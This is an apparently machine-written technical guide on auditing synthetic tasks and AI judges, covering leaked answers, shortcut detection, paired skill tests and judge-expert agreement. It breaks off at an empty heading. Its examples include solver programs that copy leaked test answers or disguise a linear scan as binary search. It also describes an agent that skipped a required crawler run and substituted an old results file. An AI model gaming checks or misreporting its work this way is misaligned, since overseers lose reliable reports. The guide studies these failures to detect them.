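Before giving the standard to a judge, two people should apply it separately to the same few dozen solutions and then compare their verdicts. Ren and colleagues used written guidelines and qualified experts, but only one expert labelled each solution, so their labels don't show how often two experts would have agreed. Where the two people differ, they should rewrite the relevant entry and test it on new solutions, because they will remember their verdicts on the old ones.

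## Checking whether a task requires its skill

With a written standard, an auditor can ask whether a solver could pass a task without using any accepted method. A practical audit has four steps. The auditor first runs the task and rejects it if it is broken, then asks a judge about each skill separately, looks for answers or rules that the task gives away, and has solvers attempt the task without the skill. Running the task comes first partly because it takes little compute, but mainly because a broken task can make a skill look necessary when it is not.

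Tan and colleagues follow a similar sequence in SKT and publish the conditions for passing each stage. They chose 2,000 skill files from a public library, using a judge to keep only files that could support tasks with objectively checkable results. For tasks with two or three files, the judge also had to find that the files had distinct roles in one coherent workflow. A proposer, DeepSeek V4 Pro, read the files and gave each one a role. It also wrote an instruction, a reference solution and an automatic evaluator. In the end, 4,000 tasks passed every stage.

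### Run the task before judging it

SKT's first stage uses ordinary code instead of a model. The code checks that the task has all its parts, that the file paths work, and that the proposer opened every skill file while writing. It then runs the reference solution in a workspace containing only the task's inputs, and the result must earn full marks from the evaluator.

This catches a reference solution that crashes or fails its own tests. It does not catch mistakes that the solution and the tests share, and these can easily arise when the proposer gets the expected outputs by running the solution. Ye and colleagues combine parametric search, a difference array and the area of a polygon in one program. A small task of that kind illustrates the problem.

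Suppose three points lie at positions 0, 1 and 2 along a line, all at height zero. Each update gives the first and last positions of a range, then the amount by which to raise or lower the points in it. The task is to find the smallest number of updates, applied in order, after which the polygon through the points has an area of at least 4. The updates are (1, 1, +4), (1, 1, −4) and (1, 1, +4), so all three move only the middle point.

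| Updates applied | Height of the middle point | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

After one update, the points form a triangle with a base of 2 and a height of 4. Its area is ½ × 2 × 4 = 4, so the correct answer is 1. Suppose the reference solution does a binary search over the number of updates, from 1 to 3. It tries 2, finds an area of zero, rules out 1 and 2, and returns 3. Binary search works here only if the area stays at or above the target after reaching it, and the second update breaks that condition.

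If the search starts from zero updates instead, the program tries 1 first and gets this input right. But a fourth update of (1, 1, +1) brings the mistake back, because the program then tries 2, moves up to 3, and returns 3. A few hand-picked tests could therefore miss the fault.

With the faulty reference, the verifier accepts only 3. A solver that applies the updates one at a time and stops when the area reaches 4 therefore fails despite giving the correct answer, while one that writes the same faulty binary search passes. An auditor comparing the two methods would see that only binary search earns the reward and might conclude that the task requires it. A brute-force program written from the problem statement alone, like those in *BenchEvolver*, would expose the fault by returning 1.

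A judge that only reads the code can miss errors like this, and *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) measured how often one did. In the paper's system, a model invents skills, such as crafting a stone pickaxe, for an agent to learn in simulated worlds. For each skill, the model writes a short program that checks whether the agent has succeeded. A judge then reviews whether the program is correct and novel and whether the agent could learn the skill. To audit the skills the judge had accepted, the researchers matched each one by hand with a verified success condition. They then ran a fixed agent for at least 150 episodes per skill and compared how often the model's program and the verified condition reported success.

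In one of the three environments, 9.6% of the accepted skills had a faulty success condition, and all of these faults concerned killing creatures. The programs counted a creature as dead when it disappeared, but creatures also disappear when they are out of the agent's sight, so an agent could sometimes earn the reward without killing anything. The other two environments had no such faults, although 4.6% of the accepted skills in one of them were exact duplicates. Bornemann and colleagues suspect that descriptions of prerequisites that the code did not implement misled the judge. An auditor can reduce that risk by removing descriptions and comments before the judge reads the code.

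The judge also accepted some skills that the agent then failed to learn. Depending on the environment, between 7.1% and 18.9% of accepted candidates failed a trial in which the agent's success rate had to rise by at least five percentage points. A longer trial might have worked, so these failures don't prove the skills were impossible. The audit covers only accepted skills, so it can't show how many good ones the judge rejected. It could also miss a faulty condition that this agent never triggered.

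### Ask about each skill separately

Suppose the proposer repairs the polygon task by keeping the end points at zero and allowing only updates that raise the points between them. The area can now only grow, so binary search gives the right answer.

A scan does too. Raising m of these points by v adds exactly m × v to the area, so a program can keep a running total and stop when it reaches the target. With 200,000 points and 200,000 updates, the scan handles each update at most once. The reference solution may have to rebuild the polygon 18 times, and if each rebuild takes up to 400,000 steps, one for every update and every point, the total could reach 7.2 million steps. Tightening the time limit would therefore rule out the reference solution before it ruled out the scan.

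A solver can complete this task without binary search or the difference array that the reference solution uses to turn a list of updates into heights, but it still needs some way to work out an area. A single verdict on all three skills, like those behind EvoTD's 93%, would not show which of them the task requires.

For each skill, an auditor should ask the judge to write the best solution it can without that skill, within the limits in the standard, and the auditor should then run it. A judge asked only "Could a solver drop this skill?" can answer without looking for another solution. If the program passes and a person confirms that it avoids the skill, the task does not require the skill. If the judge finds no such program, that is weaker evidence that the task does require the skill, because a solver may later find one the judge missed. Hiding the reference solution at this stage probably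 helps keep the judge from simply rearranging it.

Tasks with several steps need another check. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Skill-Native LLMs*, build tasks of two to ten steps, in which neighbouring steps use skills from different fields. For most fields, a proposer takes existing questions and rewrites them to fit a shared scenario. A judge then checks four things:

- Each rewritten question keeps its original answer.
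- All the steps fit the scenario.
- After the first step, every step needs the answer to the one before it.
- Neither the scenario nor an earlier step gives away a later answer.

The judge has to justify each verdict in a sentence, which makes its mistakes easier to find. If a task still fails after three attempts, He and colleagues drop it.

These rules are hard to satisfy together. The proposer may change only the tone and style of an existing question, while the judge must reject any later step that a solver could answer in isolation. Most existing questions make sense on their own, and changing their tone will not alter that.

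One of the two published examples seems to break the third rule. It begins with a geometry problem and a logic puzzle about six houses, then asks for ten product ideas that combine a Honda Civic with a Tesla Model 3. A solver could write those ideas without reading the earlier steps. In the other example, the second step does depend on the first, because it asks for the budget left after a booking made there. He and colleagues do not report how many tasks the judge rejected, so it is hard to tell how strictly it applied the rule. Even a strict judge would establish only that the steps depend on each other, and a solver that needs the previous answer may still take a shortcut to the next one.

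A task can also follow its instructions closely but demand less than its designer hoped. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to write new questions for two reading tests, CondaQA, which covers negation, and DROP, which covers reasoning about quantities. The model wrote eight questions for each passage, and further calls to a model filtered them. One DROP filter, for example, required that questions involve complex reasoning over more than one part of the passage.

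One of the researchers judged 72.8% of the resulting CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared model-written questions with human-written ones. They often rated the two equal, but when they had a preference, they chose the model's questions slightly more often. The valid model-written questions were usually easier for models to answer. On DROP, all five models tested scored at least 16 points higher on them than on the human-written questions. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, scored 90.9 instead of 74.3. Results on CondaQA were more mixed. For example, Llama 3.3 70B answered a question correctly for all four versions of its passage 51.2% of the time on the human-written set and 36.4% of the time on the model-written set.

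An easier question may still require the skill, and Gill and colleagues did not test whether models could answer without it. Their results do show that a judge can reasonably call a task valid even when it exercises the skill only lightly. The proposer was a 2024 model, so the gap may be smaller now, but there is still reason to check difficulty separately.

In the same study, the DROP filters reached 100% validity on the 16 examples the researchers used while adjusting them, but 88.7% on a larger sample. Someone who adjusts a judge's instructions on a few dozen tasks should therefore set aside other tasks for the final check.

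### Look for leaked answers and rules

A task can leak an answer or a rule. If the input file for a search task lists the correct positions in a comment, the solver can copy them without searching. If the problem statement includes advice to halve the range at each step, it leaks a rule, as EvoTD's hints can. Leaking a rule matters much more for a task about choosing a method than for one about implementing it, so the written standard should specify which skill the task is meant to exercise.

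SKT checks for both kinds of leak, first with code and then with a judge. The code searches everything the solver can see outside the skill files, and rejects exact copies of the reference answers or of the rules in those files. The judge then looks for the same information in other words. It also checks that the instruction specifies what to produce and where to save it, and that the workspace contains everything a solver needs. Otherwise, solvers might fail because of missing information, and an auditor could mistake this for dependence on the skill. The judge that He and colleagues use for multi-step tasks also looks for subtler leaks, such as a later answer that a solver could calculate from an earlier step or find by eliminating options.

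The answer options in a multiple-choice question can leak the answer as well. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) tests for this by hiding the question. Three models receive only the options, choose an answer and guess the question. A judge compares the guess with the real question. BenchMarker reports a shortcut only if the models choose correctly and the guessed question does not match the real one.

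In one example, the question is about what belongs in a recycling bin, and the options are used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Another model might notice that the other three options do not break down naturally and infer that the question is about recycling. Balepur and colleagues consider this less of a problem because the model has in effect answered the original question.

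The distinction greatly affects the results. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models chose the right answer from the options alone 83% of the time, but BenchMarker flagged shortcuts in only 6% of the questions.

For a skill audit, the lower figure may be too generous. A model that works out the topic from the options may well be using the intended skill if the question tests knowledge of recycling, but if the question tests reading, the model has passed without reading it. The models may also have answered correctly from memory, since BenchMarker found 47% of the TruthfulQA questions online.

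Unlike EvoTD, Balepur and colleagues checked the judge against people. An annotator compared real and guessed questions for 271 items. The best judge, GPT-5, agreed with the annotator on 82% of them, with a kappa of 0.61. Always answering "no shortcut" would have scored 64%. A second annotator labelled 50 of the items and agreed with the first on 84%, so the judge agreed with the first annotator almost as often as another person did. These labels show whether two questions match, but not whether a solver that sees the real question would take the shortcut. When ten models answered the complete questions, they averaged 77% both on items with a reported shortcut and on the rest.

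An auditor can adapt this test to synthetic tasks by hiding the part the skill should work on. For example, a task might show the solver a binary-search program, a list and a query, and ask it to predict the position the program returns. If the solver often gets the position right without seeing the list, the proposer may have put the answer in the same place every time.

### Let solvers attempt the task without the skill

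SKT compares a solver's scores with and without the skill files, which relies less on a judge's imagination. The solver attempts the task once in each condition, with everything else the same, and the task passes only if the attempt with the files scores higher.

Comparing one attempt with the files to one without them is a noisy test. If the files make no difference and the solver passes half the time either way, the attempt with the files will still pass while the other fails in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases. If the evaluator gives partial credit, ties are rarer, and the attempt with the files can score higher in close to 50% of cases. The test can also miss a real benefit. If the files raise the pass rate from 20% to 60%, a single pair shows the improvement only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the time.

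Repairing failed tasks can add to the false acceptances. When a task fails any stage of SKT, a model revises it using the reasons for the failure, and the new version starts again from the first stage. Restarting is sensible because a revision can undo an earlier result, but each revision also gives the task another chance to pass by luck. If the revisions never made the files useful, a task with a 25% chance of passing on each try would have a 68% chance of passing at least once in four tries.

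More attempts would help a lot. With ten attempts in each condition and a required gap of four passes, the useless files in the first example would meet the requirement about 6% of the time. The useful files, which raise the pass rate from 20% to 60%, would meet it about 61% of the time.

Repetition does not solve the problem of bundles, however. SKT provides or withholds all of a task's files together, and 62% of its tasks have two or three. Suppose a task has files A and B. Three quite different situations produce the same result when the solver has both files or neither:

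| Files available | Solver needs both | Only A matters | Either one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| A only | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| B only | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Both | Pass | Pass | Pass |

SKT compares the first row with the last, so it cannot distinguish the three columns. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not show that each file is needed. Removing one file at a time would identify a task in which only A matters. But if either file is enough, removing one at a time makes both look unnecessary, although the solver needs one of them. Testing every combination of files takes four conditions for two files and eight for three.

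Tan and colleagues examine the files one by one only later, when they collect rollouts for training. Four models attempt each accepted task through two agent programs. A rollout must earn full marks and show that the agent opened the files. The judge also checks that the agent consulted each file in time, applied it correctly and changed a concrete decision because of it, such as a formula, a threshold or the order of operations. Opening a file, paraphrasing it or citing it afterwards is not enough, and each file must contribute separately. After retries, 84.9% of the 32,000 combinations of task, model and agent program produced an accepted rollout.

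That check adds evidence about individual files, but it covers how the agent used a file in the rollout, not whether the task requires the file. An agent may take a threshold from a file and apply it correctly even though it would have chosen the same threshold without the file.

SKT also rejects tasks that are too easy. A smaller model attempts each task five times with the files, and if three or more attempts earn full marks, the task goes back for repair. The same model then analyses its attempts, looks for shortcuts and suggests ways to make the task more demanding. This makes good use of rollouts the developer already has. But a shortcut that works in only two of the five attempts doesn't trigger a repair, so an auditor should also read the successful attempts on tasks that pass this check.

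A fixed limit on the pass rate without the skill file can be more informative than a score difference. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, use such limits to build SkillGenBench, a set of 187 tasks based on code repositories and long documents. A strong model, such as GPT-5, attempts each task without a skill file, first without the source material and then with it. The task goes back for revision if the pass rate reaches 20% without the material or 50% with it. The remaining tasks must be passable with a reference skill file, which rules out impossible tasks. A person then reviews the tasks that are left.

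These limits apply to the model that ran the test, and other models may pass the tasks in other ways. On the finished benchmark, MiniMax-2.5 with no skill file solved 13.8% of the repository tasks and 23.4% of the document tasks within three tries. When Zhou and colleagues gave it skill files that models had written from a simple prompt, the averages fell slightly, to 12.2% and 21.9%. A paired test with those files would probably have found no benefit, even though every task was passable with its reference file. So when a paired test shows no score difference, the cause may be a poor skill file.

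SKT's test suits its purpose of finding tasks where skill files help, but it does not show whether a task requires a technique. A model that can already do binary search doesn't need a file about it, so a task could strictly require binary search and still show no difference in score when the file is withheld. A file could also raise the score because it contains a ready-made script or an arbitrary formatting rule.

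The nearest equivalent for a technique is to forbid it. The auditor can tell the solver to complete the search task without repeatedly discarding large parts of the list, then run the usual verifier and read any solution that passes, because the solver may have written a binary search under another name. One correct solution that avoids the technique shows that the task does not require it at the stated limits.

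Failures are harder to interpret. If 20 attempts all fail, the solver's true success rate could still be as high as 14% (95% confidence limit), and a stronger solver might do better. The auditor should also run the same solver with binary search allowed. If it still fails, the task may be too hard for that solver, and the earlier failures are not evidence that binary search is necessary.

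## Checking which method a correct solution used

In a rollout audit, a judge examines a solution that has passed the verifier and decides whether it used an accepted method at the tested step. This is easier than a task audit because the judge has to understand one solution rather than imagine every other way to solve the task. The verdict still depends heavily on what the judge reads and how the auditor words the question.

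### Four programs that pass

Take the search task with short lists. A program receives a sorted list of up to eight distinct numbers and has to return the position of one of them. The target skill is implementing binary search. Four programs pass all the tests:

- A hand-written loop looks at the middle entry, discards half the list and repeats.
- A single line calls `bisect_left`, the binary search in Python's standard library.
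- A loop scans the list from left to right.
- A table holds every test input with its answer, which the solver copied from a file left in its workspace.

The scan looks like this:

```python
def binary_search(numbers, query):
    low = 0
    while numbers[low] != query:
        low += 1    # narrow the search range
    return low
```

Despite the name and the comment, the lower boundary moves up one place at a time, so this is a linear scan.

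The simplest prompt would be "Does this program use binary search? Answer Yes or No." A judge that relies on names may answer Yes for the scan. Either answer is defensible for the library call, because the prompt does not specify whether the solver had to write the search or only choose it. The scan and the table should both get a No, but they need different repairs. The scan means that the lists are too short, while the table means that the tests leaked, perhaps for other tasks in the same workspace too. Ye and colleagues give EvoTD's judge more guidance than this, but they also accept only a one-word answer.

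### What the judge should read

For a programming task, the final code is usually the best evidence because it produced the answers that passed. The auditor can first remove the comments and give the functions neutral names, so that they no longer disguise the scan. Code that never runs can still mislead a judge. If the fourth program also contained a binary search for inputs missing from its table, a judge would find a real halving loop, but a record of the lines executed during the tests would show that the loop never ran.

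The solver's written reasoning can include information that its code doesn't, such as why it chose a method. In mathematics, the judge may have only the written solution to examine. But a solver can plan a binary search and then write a linear scan, and even reasoning that matches the solution may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

Judges also tend to accept reasoning that sounds right. In *Beyond Output Correctness*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran three existing evaluators on reasoning about coding tasks, which experts had labelled as correct or incorrect. Of the evaluators' 1,069 errors, 709 were acceptances of flawed reasoning and 360 were rejections of sound reasoning. Wrong acceptances made up 85.4% of the errors where an evaluator had not checked claims against evidence such as documentation or the surrounding code. They made up 97.3% of the errors linked to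 one evaluator's practice of comparing the reasoning with a reference it had written itself. GPT-5.2 sorted the errors by cause, and a manual review found its diagnosis valid in 61 of 65 sampled cases.

Those evaluators judged whether reasoning was correct, not which method it used, but the results are still a good reason to make the judge check a solver's account against the code.

For agents, the most useful evidence is often the record of tool calls. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a system that trains agents to give helper agents only the files and tools they need. A model writes tasks based on skill files and carries them out, and a judge then reviews each rollout. One task required the agent to run a news crawler over a 72-hour window and summarise the results. The agent had no usable browser session, so it never ran the crawler and used an old results file instead.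 The judge rejected the rollout, but a judge that saw only the finished report could easily have accepted it.

*SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents follow 79 real skill files across 177 tasks. If a question is about a file the agent should have produced, the judge sees only that file, and if it is about the process, the judge sees the tool calls. Han and colleagues introduced this rule after judges gave credit to agents that had described an output without writing it. They also tell the judge to ignore what the agent says about its intentions.

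This separation is sensible but incomplete. Each line of the tool record has a field for "intent" beside the tool's name and arguments, so the judge still seems to see some of the agent's own account. The judge may also receive only the first few tool results, each cut to 500 characters, so it could miss something decisive late in a long rollout.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that tests for an exact sequence of tool calls are brittle, because agents often find valid approaches that the designers did not expect. It recommends usually grading what an agent produced instead of the path it took. That is good advice for measuring whether an agent can do a job, but a skill audit can't follow it fully, because the scan and the binary search return the same positions. The auditor can make the check less brittle by asking only about the tested step and accepting every method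 in the written standard. Han and colleagues similarly accept any variant that the skill file allows.

### One question for each skill

Han and colleagues divide each task into an average of 7.4 checks. They use ordinary code for the checks it can do reliably. The judge does the rest one at a time, answering a closed question about a single rule.

The agent's overall score combines three measures. Trigger is 1 if the agent opened the skill file and 0 otherwise. Compliance (C) is the weighted share of required actions the agent carried out, and Boundary (B) is the weighted share of prohibitions it respected. An agent that never opens the file scores zero overall. Otherwise its score is 0.7C + 0.3B, so an agent that completes 60% of the required actions by weight and breaks no prohibition scores 0.72.

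Separate scores for opening the right file and complying with it show what an agent needs to learn. In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 opened the right file in 97.2% of runs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in only 32.4%. When they did open it, their compliance was similar, at 0.625 and 0.588. DeepSeek-V4-Pro mainly had trouble recognising when a file applied.

Combining verdicts can introduce new errors. Li and colleagues tested one evaluator that used the lowest score of any step, so a single misjudged step could give a sound solution a low score. Another averaged the step scores, so a solution with a fatal error could still score well if most of its steps were correct. A skill audit can avoid both problems by reporting each skill separately.

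*From Procedures to Permissions* uses one judge call for four questions: whether the output is correct, whether the agent respected its access limits, whether the rollout reads naturally, and whether the agent ran the skill's code. The study keeps a rollout only if it passes on all four. Of 4,413 rollouts, 2,871 passed and 1,542 failed on at least one:

| Reason for failure | Rollouts |
|---|---|
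| Incorrect or incomplete output | 895 |
| Skill not genuinely executed | 431 |
| Unnatural rollout | 385 |
| Access violation | 129 |

The 431 rollouts are 9.8% of all rollouts, not of those with correct solutions, and some of the 431 may also have had a wrong output, since a rollout can fail for several reasons. The judge accepted the output in 3,518 rollouts, and 647 of these failed for another reason. Access violations and unnatural rollouts can explain at most 514 of the 647, so between 133 and 431 must have failed on skill use. By the judge's verdicts, between 3.8% and 12.3% of the rollouts with a correct output therefore did not genuinely execute the skill. An exact figure would require published counts of how the failure reasons overlap.

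Anthropic recommends a separate judge call for each question. Separate calls prevent the answer to one question from influencing the next. For example, a judge that has just marked the output wrong may be more likely to report that the agent did not use the skill. Separate calls cost more, so an auditor could first compare them with a single combined call on a labelled sample.

### Rules that would hold without the skill file

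SKT's check on how an agent used a skill file cannot show whether the agent would have done the same without it. To address this, Han and colleagues hide the file and ask whether a strong model would behave the same way given only the task. They drop any rule the model would follow anyway. For example, a rule to limit requests per user at a threshold set in the file could survive. Many models know about rate limits but would have little reason to choose that exact arrangement.

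Reviewers from different model families then challenge each remaining rule. At least two must confirm that the behaviour is hard to produce without the skill file. If any reviewer finds a believable way to produce it without the file, the researchers give the rule less weight or rebuild the task.

This check works much better for skill files than for general techniques. Any strong model can write a binary search unaided, so the check would discard the behaviour that a binary-search audit looks for. It also favours unusual conventions over common good practice, and a score based on what remains mostly measures how closely an agent follows a particular document.

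### Reasons, quotations and an "unclear" answer

A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so reasons that come after a verdict can't influence it, though a model that reasons privately first may already have considered them. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, have their judge work through a mathematical solution and classify any errors as calculation, logic, concept or omission before it answers yes or no. Han and colleagues ask for the verdict first, followed by a reason of at most 25 words.

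Asking the judge for its reasons before its verdict seems the better default for a rollout audit, because the judge has to find the tested step before it can classify the method. Short reasons after the verdict still help a person check the results.

Ren and colleagues ask their judge for an analysis of the essential steps, a verdict, a type of shortcut and a quotation of the decisive evidence. Quotations are especially useful with code, because a simple program can confirm that the quoted lines appear in the solution and an expert can go straight to them. A judge could still draw a wrong conclusion from an accurate quotation, for example by quoting the scan's `low += 1` and describing it as halving.

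It also helps to have the judge record the method each solution used. If the auditor later decides that library calls should count, they can use the stored labels to correct the verdicts without rerunning the judge. The labels need to be more concrete than Ren and colleagues' shortcut types, on which their early judge and the experts often disagreed. "Scans in order" and "calls a library search" should be easier to tell apart, but the auditor needs expert labels to confirm this.

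Anthropic suggests letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, so that it does not have to invent an answer. Han and colleagues allow their judge only Yes or No, although the people who audited the benchmark could also mark an item "not applicable". Those people agreed with each other on 86 of 100 sampled items, which shows how clear the items were, not how accurate the judge was. An "unclear" answer can mean that the evidence is incomplete or that the standard does not cover the method. The judge should specify which, because the auditor can supply missing evidence, but a person has to decide how to treat a method the standard does not cover. If the judge answers "unclear" too often, the audit will cover mainly the easy cases.

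### A prompt for the four programs

Here is a short prompt that follows these choices:

> The program below passed the tests for this task: return the position of a given number in a sorted list. Judge only how it finds that position. Ignore names, comments and code that does not affect the result.
>
> 1. Quote the lines that find the position.
> 2. Explain in one or two sentences how they work on a list of eight numbers.
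> 3. Choose the method: own halving search, library search, scan, stored answers, other, or cannot tell.
> 4. Does the program get its answer from its own search, in which each comparison discards a large share of the remaining entries? Reply Yes, No or Unclear. If you chose "other" or "cannot tell", reply Unclear and explain what you would need to know.

The earlier standard listed scanning as a shortcut but did not mention stored answers. Under its rule for unlisted methods, the first program of that kind would go to a person. The prompt assumes that this person has since added stored answers to the shortcuts. The standard then implies these verdicts:

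| Program | Implements binary search? | Chooses binary search? | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written halving loop | Yes | Yes | Keep it |
| Library call | No | Yes | Keep it only if the label is about choosing a method |
| Linear scan | No | No | Use longer lists or a stricter limit |
| Stored answers | No | No | Remove the leaked tests and check other rollouts |

The second column gives the verdict for this task, whose target skill is implementation. The third column depends only on the method label, so an auditor can fill it in without running the judge again.

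Question 2 is mainly meant to catch the scan. A judge that has to explain what happens on eight numbers should notice that `low` moves from 0 to 1 to 2, whereas a halving search would start near the middle. If the answers to questions 3 and 4 contradict each other, such as "scan" and "Yes", a program can send the rollout to a person.

The prompt may still fail, so the auditor should try it on programs with known methods before using it. Han and colleagues test each automatic check on one rollout that should pass and one that should fail. The auditor could use the four programs here in the same way, plus the version with an unused binary search under its table. These are too few to measure the judge's error rate, but if the judge misidentifies the method in any of them, the prompt needs more work.

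### One judge or several

The same judge can give different verdicts on the same rollout. Han and colleagues rescored 83 fixed rollouts three times with the same judge, rules and prompt. The overall score for a single rollout, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Disagreement was greatest for rollouts with middling scores. The ranking of models barely changed because each model's score was averaged over many tasks, but that averaging doesn't help a developer who uses verdicts to keep or discard individual rollouts. In the benchmark itself, the judge answers each question twice, and a further check settles disagreements.

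Wen and colleagues ask their judge about each solution three times and report the results under three rules: at least one approval, a majority, or all three. Requiring all three approvals lets through fewer flawed solutions but also rejects more good ones. For example, suppose the judge's errors are independent. If it wrongly approves 20% of flawed solutions each time, only 0.8% of them will get all three approvals. If it wrongly rejects 10% of good solutions each time, 27.1% of them will be rejected under this rule.

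Repeated judgments are probably not independent, because a judge that mistakes the scan for a binary search because of its name will probably do so again. Repeating the judgment removes random variation, but a different model has at least some chance of catching a consistent misreading.

*From Procedures to Permissions* checks its judge, GLM-5.2, against a second model, GPT-6 Sol. On 100 randomly chosen rollouts, the two gave the same overall decision 91% of the time. They would agree about 55% of the time by chance if both accepted about 65% of rollouts, as GLM-5.2 did in the full set. But neither model is an expert, and both could make the same mistakes. The 91% also measures agreement on the combined decision across all four questions, not on the question about skill use alone.

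Ren and colleagues found that a single judge agreed with expert labels on 71.6% of solutions, and a majority vote of three models agreed on 75.4%. Some of that gain may have come from the prompts, which the researchers also revised between the two versions. For a large audit, a practical compromise is to use one judge on everything, then send a second model the unclear cases and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, the second model would never check the first judge's confident mistakes.

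### Counting only answers with sound reasoning

Researchers have also used judges in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. The usual measure is Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem gives the right answer. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better than their base models on a single attempt, but that the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. They concluded that the base models could already find the correct solutions and that training only made those solutions more likely.

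Wen and colleagues reply that Pass@K gives credit for right answers that come from bad reasoning. In one example, a base model's solution relied on the false assumption that a rhombus must be a square, contained further mistakes, and still reached the correct answer of 480. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct.

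For one problem, let G be the number of attempts, C the number with a correct answer, and D the number with a correct answer and correct reasoning. Then:

Pass@K = 1 − (G − C choose K) / (G choose K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − D choose K) / (G choose K)

The fraction is the chance that K attempts drawn from the total of G all fail. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem, four reach the right answer, and one of those four has sound reasoning. With K = 5, Pass@5 is 1 − 6/252, or 97.6%, and CoT-Pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. Each metric's final score is its average over all problems.

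Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the judge. On two sets of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model caught up on Pass@K but stayed behind on CoT-Pass@K even at 1,024 attempts. The gap was clearest on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The benefit was less clear on two other mathematics tests, perhaps because the base model could already solve the problems or had seen them before. The trained model showed no improvement on a fifth test, which included many physics problems.

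These results weaken the case that training adds only efficiency, but they depend on the judge's accuracy. Wen and colleagues checked difficult cases by hand but did not measure the judge's error rates on a labelled sample. Even rare errors matter when a model makes many attempts. If a model produces 100 right answers with flawed reasoning and the judge wrongly approves 2% of such answers, the chance that it approves at least one is 87%. Such errors would probably help the base model and hide part of the gap. The judge also treats missing steps as a fault, so if the base model's sound solutions are terser, the judge may reject too many of them and exaggerate the gap.

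For a skill audit, D should instead be the number of correct rollouts that used an accepted method. Ren and colleagues report a similar measure for single attempts, the share of all solutions that are correct and contain no shortcut. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% on this measure, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 48.1%.

Wen and colleagues also argue theoretically that training on answers alone can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance of a right answer when the reasoning is correct, β the chance when it is not, and p the share of attempts with correct reasoning. In GRPO, which compares each reward with the group's average, the expected score for an attempt with correct reasoning is (1 − p)(α − β)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If correct reasoning gives the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does, this score is positive and training reinforces correct reasoning.

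The same formula applies to methods, but the target skill may not be the more reliable method. In the earlier short-list example, the pass rate for binary search (α) is lower than the pass rate for scanning (β), so the expected score for binary search is negative.

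## How often judges agree with experts, and where they fail

A judge prompt that handles a few known programs correctly may still fail on thousands of unread rollouts. To find out how often it fails, an auditor has to compare the judge's verdicts with expert labels. Ren and colleagues did this for shortcuts in August 2026. Their panel of three judges agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions but found only 61.2% of the shortcuts the experts had confirmed.

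### A panel of judges against subject experts

Ren and colleagues collected answers from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to hard questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They used an early judge to help choose 300 solutions, 107 of which it had flagged, because a random sample might have contained too few shortcuts. Experts with PhDs in the relevant subject labelled the solutions blind. The researchers used 180 solutions to revise the prompts and choose the judges for the panel, and kept the other 120 for one final test. Agreement between the panel and the experts was 75.7% on the first group and 75.0% on the second, so the panel does not seem to have been overfitted to the first.

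The panel consists of the same three models that wrote the solutions. It normally flags a solution if at least two judges do, but no model judges its own work. In that case the other two vote, and both must agree. The published counts cover 293 of the 300 solutions, and the counts for each subject follow from the published percentages:

| Subject | Shortcuts found | Genuine solutions flagged | Agreement with experts | Agreement if every verdict were "genuine" |
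|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 34 of 45 (76%) | 9 of 53 (17%) | 79.6% | 54.1% |
| Physics | 15 of 26 (58%) | 7 of 72 (10%) | 81.6% | 73.5% |
| Chemistry | 14 of 32 (44%) | 16 of 65 (25%) | 64.9% | 67.0% |
| All | 63 of 103 (61%) | 32 of 190 (17%) | 75.4% | 64.8% |

In chemistry, a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the experts slightly more often than the panel did. The panel agreed with experts most often in physics, mainly because most physics solutions were genuine, but it found a larger share of the shortcuts in mathematics than in physics. An auditor should therefore report sensitivity and specificity for each subject. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) makes a similar case for judges in general, since two judges with the same overall accuracy can fail for different reasons.

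These error rates come from votes by two judges, whereas Ren and colleagues used three for most of their audit. Every labelled solution came from a member of the panel, so only two judges voted on each. For the eight models outside the panel, three judges voted and two flags were enough. That rule probably catches more shortcuts and raises more false alarms, but the differences can't be measured without expert labels for those models' solutions.

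### What the judges missed

Ren and colleagues examined the early judge's disagreements with the experts. The judge tended to accept text that looked like a derivation, while the experts checked whether the solver had done the decisive work. In one solution, the solver claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The judge accepted the claim, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867. In chemistry, the judge often missed solutions in which the solver had recalled a compound and then added text that read like analysis. To catch these, the judge would have had to work out the composition of rival compounds itself.

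A judge that can run calculations might do better, but Ren and colleagues did not test one. They tested a model that looks for incorrect steps, which flagged 53.0% of genuine, correct solutions for small slips and passed 14.7% of the shortcuts.

In some of the false alarms, the judge labeled honest mistakes as fabrication or complete case analyses as brute force. Two false alarms arose because the question was faulty, and about 3% of the sampled questions had faults. Correct rollouts should contain fewer honest mistakes, so an audit of them may have a lower false-alarm rate than these figures suggest.

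### How difficulty changes the result

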